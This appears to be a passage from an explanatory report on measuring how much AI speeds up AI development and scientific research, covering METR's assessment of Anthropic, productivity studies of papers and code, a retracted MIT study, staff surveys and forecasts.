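According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes that adding recent internal models raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old rate.

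At 15 points a year, a one-time jump of 7.5 points puts a company six months ahead of its old schedule, and it stays six months ahead. But if the slope doubles, the company gains another year on that schedule every year. A reader of METR's assessment replotted its graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

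Adding unreleased models can also mislead if analysts date them differently from released ones. Suppose a company releases each model two months after finishing it. If analysts date older models by release and the newest by the end of training, a year of progress appears to take ten months, and the slope looks 20% too steep. Using the same kind of date throughout avoids this.

### What else changed at the same time

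The strongest rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method that had already sped up its competitors. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points per year until April 2024 and 15 points per year afterwards. The speedup began around the time reasoning models appeared, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it.

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this earlier acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's line steepened by a similar factor about a year later. Each company sped up once, roughly twofold, so the pace of the industry did not double twice. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models could explain both changes.

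This explanation weakens the argument that a research breakthrough could not have had such a lasting effect, because OpenAI's acceleration seems to have come from a change of method and lasted for years. METR saw internal data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and may have had good reason to reject the comparison, but readers of the public version can't tell whether it did.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the original change. Models released in October 2025 came from research done earlier that year, when METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI now accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution must have grown while theirs shrank. This is possible, but the index alone can't distinguish it from one lasting cause, because there are too few models.

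Including models from every developer lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that tests may have understated the ability of Anthropic's early models, which would make Anthropic's later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, it suggests that other companies may tune their models to do well on tests more than Anthropic does, which would make the whole industry's earlier progress look faster than it was.

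The public scores of the best models from any developer show little sign of a second acceleration before the summer. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year, the same rate as after the change in 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ, but OpenAI's rate of progress had not doubled even though its researchers were also using agents heavily by the end of this period.

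This is evidence that much of Anthropic's acceleration up to mid-2026 was catching up. It is weaker evidence about the months since then, when agents improved and staff at both companies used them far more. METR noted in July that any trend in capabilities lags behind the research that produces it, so the effect of this year's agents may only now be appearing in new models.

Higher spending is another possible cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and on computing power for experiments. METR had information on both, but the public cannot see how much each contributed.

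### Work without a clear score

Even a precisely measured slope would describe progress only on the tests in the index, most of which have answers that a computer can check. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high, and Epoch gives the same warning about the acceleration it found.

The scale has no natural unit. In the kind of statistical model that Epoch's analysts used for their mathematics score, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of answering a typical question correctly by 2.7. An AI model with a 20% chance of success would reach 40% after one unit and 65% after two. A steadily rising score therefore means steadily improving odds on test questions, which might correspond to a small or a very large change in how useful the AI model is to a researcher.

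Records of real work suggest that agents can handle only much shorter tasks than the capabilities index would predict. Naam estimates from the companies' data that agents complete 80% of tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Predictions based on the index are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

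This gap exists partly because OpenAI's researchers are specialists who work faster than the programmers METR timed. Researchers may also give agents vague requests and clarify them later, which counts as a failure if the agent has to succeed alone. The gap shows that agents in these companies can't work unaided for as long as test scores suggest. AI may still save their researchers a lot of time, since an agent that needs two corrections can save most of a day.

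OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which does not rely on test questions. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's published scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly up to GPT-6.2. This supports the idea that some part of the company's research has sped up recently.

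Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, including everything it gains from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't fully capture how much more capable GPT-5.2 was than GPT-4. Scores also depend on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces, which makes them hard to compare across companies. OpenAI says it had little text to test on that its models hadn't already seen.

### Which measurements now exist

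In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed a set of metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They argued that no single metric is enough. Companies have since published several, at least in part:

- *Tests of research ability.* Anthropic's optimisation test and METR's speedrun are examples, and these are the most developed of the metrics.
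- *Staff surveys.* Both companies run them, though people misjudge their own speed.
- *Researchers' time.* OpenAI's November update covers how its researchers divide their time. The documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because of hiring.
- *AI's role in important decisions.* OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. This is only an indirect measure, since a short answer can settle a large decision.
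- *Spending on computing compared with staff.* OpenAI has published the cost of its agents at customer prices, which may be well above what it costs the company to run them.

Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking the number of researchers and how companies divide their computing power between uses. METR saw both at Anthropic, but the public has only partial figures and outside estimates. These two measures would help most in determining whether AI or a rival explanation accounts for faster progress.

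Researchers have run randomized comparisons of people and AI on small research tasks, such as METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script, but no company has published one covering its normal research. There are also few measures of oversight. Anthropic checked past changes to its code and found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Chan and colleagues want companies to also measure how often human reviewers miss errors made by AI, which is a more worrying problem.

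Companies may never publish their most sensitive figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence and release industry-wide totals. Officials could then check a claim like Anthropic's without giving its competitors the roadmap McCandlish fears. But there are so few leading companies that even totals could reveal a good deal about each one.

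## Published papers and company code as evidence

Outsiders can't check most of what AI companies record about themselves, but scientific papers and much software are public, so researchers have looked for AI's effects there too. These records cover millions of people and begin well before language models existed. However, researchers have to infer who used AI, and a count of papers or code changes measures how much people produced, which may differ from how much progress they made.

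### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, receive 4.84 times as many citations, and become project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI research as a whole covers a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other research, and the papers that follow it up cite one another 22% less.

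"AI" in this study mostly means methods other than language models. The most common include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques far older than ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts, and twelve experts checked a sample of its answers. BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed papers. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. This method would count a chemist who trained a neural network to predict reactions in 2016 as using AI, but not one who drafted every paper with ChatGPT in 2024 and never mentioned it. The data from 2023 onwards, when language models spread, support only a preliminary analysis.

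The threefold difference in output also doesn't measure how much AI increases a scientist's output. Well-funded laboratories may adopt new methods first, and they would publish more anyway. Prolific scientists are also more likely to count as AI users, because one AI paper is enough and they have more chances to publish one. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would be nine times as likely to count as an AI user as one with three, even if AI had no effect on anyone's output.

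Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers, found that AI users still did better, and concluded that AI itself contributes. That comparison can't remove bias that comes from papers published later in a career, and the researchers accept that they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

Junior scientists who used AI took an expected 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for the rest. But the analysis left out everyone still publishing after 2022, so it contains almost no information about language models.

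### Has science narrowed?

Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a point in space, with papers on similar topics close together, and found that batches of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than batches of other papers. This figure compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science narrowed over time. Papers that share a method probably resemble each other anyway, and AI papers make up so little of the total that science as a whole could have broadened in the meantime. The more worrying result is that AI use clusters in areas with plenty of data, since this could draw people away from important questions that have little.

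Hao and colleagues got the 22% figure by counting how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. These papers cite each other less when the earlier work used AI, which Hao and colleagues interpret as "lonely crowds" gathering around popular problems and sometimes duplicating each other's work. Another explanation is that many AI papers supply a tool, and a geologist and a doctor who use the same tool have little reason to cite each other. This would fit the study's finding that the papers citing an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers.

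Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked directly for changes after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured topic diversity by how little the terms in two randomly chosen papers overlap. Diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been falling for years, and the fall slowed slightly. In the health and life sciences it seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but most of the drop came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles that more and more papers include, and it largely disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases.

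Of 14,484 common words, 796 became noticeably more frequent after 2022. "Delve" rose until 2024, then fell as people learned to associate it with ChatGPT. Most other trends, including the length of papers and the number of authors, continued much as before. These results are decent evidence that language models had not damaged scientific writing across the board by 2025. They are much weaker evidence that language models had not transformed science, because a field could double its rate of discovery without changing its vocabulary, and slow effects would not show up in three years of data.

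### What happens when authors adopt language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed individual authors over time instead of comparing users with non-users at one time. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To learn what AI writing looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They counted an author as an adopter starting with the author's first abstract from 2023 or later that resembled the rewrites.

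After adopting AI, authors increased their output relative to similar authors who had not adopted it. The increase was 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social sciences). Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, between 43% and 89%, compared with between 24% and 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making it easier to write in English.

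Amdahl's law gives a rough check on that explanation. If AI helped only with writing and authors worked the same hours, a 36% rise in papers would require writing to have taken at least 27% of the time spent on each paper, even if AI made writing instantaneous. The 89% rise in biology would require at least 47%, which is hard to believe in a field where experiments can take months. The AI of 2023 did not make writing instantaneous, so the actual shares would have to be higher.

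AI may have helped with other work, such as data analysis. Some authors may also have had a backlog of finished experiments to write up, in which case part of the gain would end once they cleared it. Selection probably matters too, because an author can count as an adopter only by submitting a paper, so adoption dates will tend to fall in productive periods. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not present their estimates as causal.

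They also examined whether good writing still goes with good research. They measured the complexity of the writing based on sentence and word length, and the quality of the research by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

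This does not mean that using AI makes research worse. Complex prose may only be a sign that AI wrote more of the paper, and authors with weak results may rely on it more. Even so, editors have lost a quick, rough way to spot weak papers just as the number of papers is rising. If journals spend longer on each submission, the extra work for reviewers will offset some of the time that authors save.

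Authors who adopted language models later cited more books, and works that were slightly newer and less often cited. So AI may lead individual scientists to read more widely, even if research that uses AI methods concentrates on fewer topics.

### AI-written code in public projects

Software offers a similar test, with more detailed records. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) examined more than 30 million commits of Python code by 160,097 developers to public projects on GitHub. They trained a classifier on human-written functions (small, self-contained blocks of code) and AI-written functions that did similar jobs. Given one of each, the classifier ranks the AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

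By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions by American developers. Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer's output at different times and estimated that going from no AI code to 29% raised the number of commits by 3.6%. Experienced developers gained 6.2%. Newer developers used AI for more of their code (37%) but had no statistically significant gain, perhaps because they were slower to notice its mistakes.

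The gap between 29% and 3.6% shows that the share of AI-written code is a poor measure of productivity. If AI had written 29% of the code without taking any of developers' time, and they had spent the time saved on more of the same work, output would have risen by 41%. Developers also have to decide what to build, and then read, test and correct what AI produces.

The 3.6% estimate is probably too low, because errors in identifying AI code make heavy and light use look more similar than they are. Daniotti and colleagues calculate from earlier experiments that using AI for 29% of code should raise productivity by 6% to 15.7%. Commits are also a crude measure, and the study did not assess code quality.

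Another problem with counting the code people write is that they may soon delete it. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity in the code editors of 400 developers who used AI and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote considerably more code but also deleted considerably more. Developers in an accompanying survey said AI had made them more productive but had changed little else about how they worked.

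### A company that demanded twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied newer tools in a very favourable setting. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI tools without limits and gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

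The company reached its target in the tenth month. The table compares the period before the order with April 2026.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

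Other things changed at the company over these two years, so not all of the doubling is due to AI. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of other developers in the same month. They estimated a gain of about 12% when a developer started using AI and 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the gain is uncertain, because two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

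When managers turn a measure into a target, people may raise the number without doing more work. The easiest way here would have been to split work into smaller pull requests, but the typical request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output barely moved when the order was issued, and rose only as each developer took up AI. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. So developers seem to have written more real code, though nobody measured its value to customers.

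The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The growth in pull requests, combined with the shares in the table, means that the number no person looked at rose about ninefold. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than comparable ones not written by AI.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. That figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In projects begun before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only 12%, which was not statistically significant. This resembles METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers working on large, old projects.

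The company's gain is more than ten times the 3.6% that Daniotti and colleagues found, but the Daniotti data end in 2024, before agents were common, and include many people who used AI lightly. He and colleagues, who studied the company, consider their estimate closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. A researcher uplift of 1.5 could be a reasonable guess for a keen software team in 2026, if a pull request is worth as much as it used to be.

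### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that for a time seemed to provide strong evidence of AI's effect on discovery itself. It described a randomized trial with 1,018 scientists at an American company. Those with an AI tool for designing materials supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

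This study seemed to offer the evidence people wanted, with random assignment, working laboratory scientists and results that ran from idea to product. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the best-known economists at MIT, praised it. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Acemoglu and Autor, who had raised concerns, warned that the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, later reported that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the entire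 study. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the permission to use them. Corning and 3M, two large materials companies, told the newspaper that they had neither run such an experiment nor shared data with him.

Ben Shindel, a materials scientist, listed the warning signs in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* on the day of MIT's statement. Few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and even fewer spread them so evenly over metals, polymers and biological materials. Nearly every result was clean and highly significant. The paper also scored each new material's novelty on a single scale that supposedly worked for both alloys and polymers. Shindel thought this made little sense, but most of the paper's readers were economists.

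Shindel had seen the press coverage at the time but hadn't bothered to read the paper, because its conclusion sounded unsurprising. That probably helps explain how far the paper spread. People already expected AI to speed up discovery, the paper estimated by how much, and there was no comparable study to contradict it. Nobody could check the data because the company was anonymous.

Anonymous companies and private data are common in this field. The firm in the study by He and colleagues is also anonymous, and most of METR's evidence on Anthropic is secret. Unlike with the materials paper, several researchers handled the data in both cases, and He and colleagues published their analysis code. Still, a reader should be wary of any argument that depends on a single such study. Without the materials paper, there is hardly any experimental evidence for or against the claim that AI helps laboratory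 scientists, roughly as was the case before November 2024.

### Could more papers mean slower progress?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI could do harm by making scientists more productive. The number of papers has long grown exponentially, while several attempts to measure scientific progress suggest that it has been flat or slowing, which they call the production-progress paradox. Universities and funders reward scientists for publishing, so a tool that makes papers easier to produce will lead to more papers whether or not anyone learns more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI may benefit individual scientists without benefiting science as a whole.

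They also expect errors to cause harm. Many scientists use AI methods without the necessary training, and scientific software is often badly written and poorly checked. AI also lets people predict things without understanding them, which could lead researchers to hold on to a mistaken theory for longer.

An invented example shows how extra papers could slow a field down. A scientist has time to read 50 of the 500 papers published in a field each year, and 50 of the 500 are valuable. If the scientist chooses at random, five of the papers they read will be valuable on average. AI then doubles the number of papers to 1,000, of which 60 are valuable. The field has produced 20% more valuable papers, but the scientist reads an average of only three.

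The example assumes that the scientist cannot tell good papers from bad. Telling them apart is harder when writing quality is no longer a signal, but AI can also help people search. If it helped the scientist find even one more valuable paper in every 20 read, the loss in the example would disappear.

The paradox is weak evidence that publishing more slows science down. If ideas were getting harder to find, there would also be more papers and less progress from each, even if the papers did no harm. The divergence began long before language models, so it can't show their effect on science. Bekkerman and colleagues found no general decline in the quality of the writing they measured, though weak research can be well written.

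Paper counts measure benefits just as poorly. The paper that introduced AlphaFold counts once, the same as a paper nobody reads. If AI helped scientists make fewer but better discoveries, the counts would fall.

The essay also opens with forecasts such as a century of progress in a decade. One reader of a repost, *How AI could slow scientific progress*, called this framing misleading. Those forecasts concern future AI that could do research itself, possibly outside universities and their incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against treating more papers as progress, but they do not show that AI is slowing science or that much more capable systems would.

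### What would count as discovery

A better measure would record what people can now do or explain that they couldn't before. Citations aren't enough because they partly reflect fashion, and accurate prediction isn't enough either. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which described known electrical and magnetic effects and also implied undetected waves that later became the basis of radio. An AI trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without leading anyone to radio.

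One option is to track a technology's performance, such as the efficiency of solar cells or the cost of reading a genome. These records go back decades and are hard to inflate by publishing more papers, but they miss discoveries that open a new direction, as radio did. Another option is to have experts list a field's open problems in advance and record when someone solves each one. That prevents people from deciding afterwards that whatever AI achieved was important, but it leaves out questions nobody had thought to ask.

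Researchers could count how many new materials manufacturers are using ten years later. Shindel points out that a new material's value often lies in being durable, cheap and easy to make, which headline properties such as refractive index do not capture. This count comes closest to measuring timeline compression, but it takes a decade to get.

Important discoveries are also rare, so luck has a large effect on the count. Suppose a field makes ten major discoveries a year and AI raises the rate to 15. Researchers would need about four years of records before the change and four after it to distinguish the increase from chance. If the field started at one discovery a year, Amodei's guess for the advances that drive most progress in biology, they would need about 40 years on each side to detect the same 50% increase. Even at that rate, a tenfold speedup would stand out within a year or two. Counting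 major discoveries could therefore test the boldest forecasts fairly quickly once the AI they describe exists, but it can't show whether today's tools make biology one and a half times as fast.

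## What scientists report and what forecasters expected

Scientists can say now whether AI saves them time, whereas counting discoveries takes years. OpenAI put this question to scientists in *Science at the Frontier*, a study it released on 6 November 2026. It surveyed 251 scientists and separately analysed more than 580,000 ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists, according to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*, which summarises an article in *Nature*.

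### Scientists' own estimates

The scientists in the survey said ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast. They thought programming would take almost three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting the answers. If they forgot to count that time, the gains are smaller than they reported.

Scientists expected AI to have larger effects in future. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that 98% thought AI would speed up discovery, and about half thought it could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years. More than a fifth thought it could cut the time needed for a discovery from ten years to three.

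For a discovery ten years away to arrive three to six years sooner, research would have to go 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast on average. For it to arrive in only three years, research would have to go 3.3 times as fast. Doing every task twice as fast would not be enough for that, so the most optimistic fifth must expect AI to get much better or to make some steps unnecessary.

Scientists reported speedups on individual tasks, so researcher uplift is smaller. For example, a scientist might spend eight hours of a 40-hour week programming and four hours thinking of ideas. If AI made the programming three times as fast and the thinking twice as fast, but helped with nothing else, the scientist's uplift would be only 1.22.

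More than two thirds of the 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, but *Science at the Frontier* found that more than half of the average user's messages were about reading and writing. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites OpenAI figures for June and July in which ideas and hypotheses made up only 7% of research requests to ChatGPT. The pattern also depends on the product. In a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, 42% involved data analysis and modelling.

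The scientists in the study had applied for a free plan, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which opened in July. Applicants for such a plan are probably keener on AI than their colleagues. The scientists sent about 320 messages each in at most 18 weeks, or at least 17 a week. OpenAI says that 1.3 million people send ChatGPT about 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, or six or seven each. The comparison is rough, because the second figure counts only messages on those subjects, but it suggests that the study covered unusually heavy users.

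OpenAI also used a program to sort the messages by type, and to protect privacy, nobody read them to check its work. The company sells the product it was studying. The scientists' answers may still be right, but the study had no comparison group to show how long the same tasks take without AI.

### Surveys inside Anthropic

Staff at AI companies report much larger gains. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said Claude made them 50% more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. By March 2026, Kwa notes, staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls in October, people using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude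 Mythos 5.

| When | AI in use | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude | 1.5 times |
| March 2026 | Claude | 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times |
| October 2026 | best internal model | about 12 times |

The questions and respondents differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but an eightfold rise in 14 months is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. With Greenblatt's exponent and his split between algorithms and computing power, a researcher uplift of 12 would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, whereas METR's best guess implies that AI had made it about 1.8 times as fast. Delay may explain part of the gap, since the models METR measured came from research done over the preceding months. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered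 the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

Some of the reported gain also comes from low-value tasks. In the August 2025 survey, staff used Claude for 60% of their work, and 27% of that was work they would not otherwise have done, which suggests that about 16% of all their work was new. If that new work had been worth nothing, the 50% gain would fall to about 26%. The true figure is probably between the two.

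A few enthusiasts can greatly raise the average reported gain. A post quoted by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, discusses an Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 but a mean of more than 3, so some must have given very high numbers. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and looked closely at seven who had put the gain in the value of their work at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

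Anthropic ran a different kind of staff survey, asking 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Their answers were its main evidence that the model could not automate research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found problems with almost every part of the survey.

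The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. The wording may also have pushed people towards low answers, because the title named the risk level that the survey was supposed to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

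Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not those whose answers suggested less risk. Four of them moved to the lowest answer and the fifth never answered directly, yet Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it received only summaries of them. The sample was also so small that, even if the 16 had been randomly chosen from Anthropic's researchers, the share of all its researchers who would initially have given a higher answer could have been anywhere from about 14% to 56%.

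METR also doubted that the employees were well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Its trials had shown that developers misjudge how AI affects their own speed. Judging what a new model might do with better tools is even harder, especially for people who have barely used it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but relied on outside evidence, such as months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. It added that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing any researcher entirely, so even a perfectly run survey would have provided little evidence about speed. The survey's flaws probably made AI look weaker than it is. The productivity polls probably err in the opposite direction, so no single correction would fix both.

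### How the forecasts compare

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of AI speeding up its own development. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when AI will match the best human programmers, partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. The forecast counts a task as done only if the AI does it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person.

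METR's best guess is that by October 2026 AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to algorithmic progress about 2.2 times as fast. thezvi judges that this is several months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is too uncertain to confirm this, because its low and high figures correspond to algorithmic progress 1.4 and 3.4 times as fast. The low figure is below the scenario's pace for early 2026, and the high figure is above its pace for January 2027.

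Greenblatt was probably too cautious. According to thezvi, he expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But his forecast could still be about right. Lorica notes that METR's figure is only 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, it would have contributed a speedup of 1.32, barely above his range.

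Anthropic's own estimates rose during the year. In April it said that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a lasting doubling of progress, and that AI was helping with engineering more than with research judgment. The system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

Comparing forecasts with self-reports instead of measurements gives a more dramatic result. In the post wunan quotes, the writer argued that even *AI 2027* would have underestimated progress if heavy users' answers were taken at face value, but suspected that those answers were inflated. The answers also describe researcher uplift, whereas *AI 2027*'s figures are for the speed of research, which should rise less.

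In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, for more formal predictions about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. METR defined progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

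The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs.

Nobody can score these predictions yet. The last possible two-year period covers 2027 and 2028, and progress would have to average three times the old pace over that period. If the pace were already twice the old one at the start of 2027 and doubled again at a steady percentage rate by the end of 2028, it would average 2.9 times the old pace, just short of the threshold. One company's score on an index is a poor measure of the whole field's effective compute, but if METR's central estimate is roughly right,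 8% now looks low.

The two groups disagreed far more about what such an acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The median superforecaster put each below 0.5%, while the median expert put each above 18%. The gap did not close when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Experts generally thought such an acceleration would mean that AI could match people at most work, while many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would still prevent such rapid change. These estimates are uncertain because only 18 people took part. Better measurements of research speed would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about the effects of faster research.

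The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a more recent panel, which forecast when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters expected this milestone sooner than experts did, which reverses the usual order. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts tended to expect more progress than superforecasters whenever the two disagreed.

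Even the superforecasters may be underestimating progress on the test. Naam's comparison of test scores with company records implies that models' scores on the capabilities index already correspond to an 80% time horizon of about six hours at Google and nine at OpenAI. But in the companies' own records, agents are 80% reliable only on tasks lasting minutes. A forecast can therefore be too pessimistic about a benchmark and too optimistic about ordinary work.

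The boldest recent forecasts extend the latest trend. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. This assumes that AI will take over the remaining tasks as fast as it took over earlier ones, but so far AI's judgment has improved more slowly than its coding.

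### What self-reports are still good for

People's estimates of their own speed are unreliable, but the ratio between two of their answers can be more useful, because it is still correct if they exaggerate both by the same factor. METR asked its 349 respondents how much more valuable AI made their work at three dates. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The 1.3 may well be too high, since METR's trial from that period found that AI slowed work down. The rise to 2 is better evidence that AI became more helpful during the year, but people recalled the first figure a year later and may have exaggerated the change.

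Answers also depend on what people have read. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial. This makes it risky to compare the gains reported by staff at different companies.

Comparing tasks avoids some of these problems, because a person's general enthusiasm for AI should inflate all their answers. The ranking of tasks is therefore more trustworthy than the speedups themselves. In OpenAI's survey, scientists reported larger gains for programming than for ideas. This agrees with Anthropic's account of where AI helps its staff, and with tests in which models did better at coding than at judging research.

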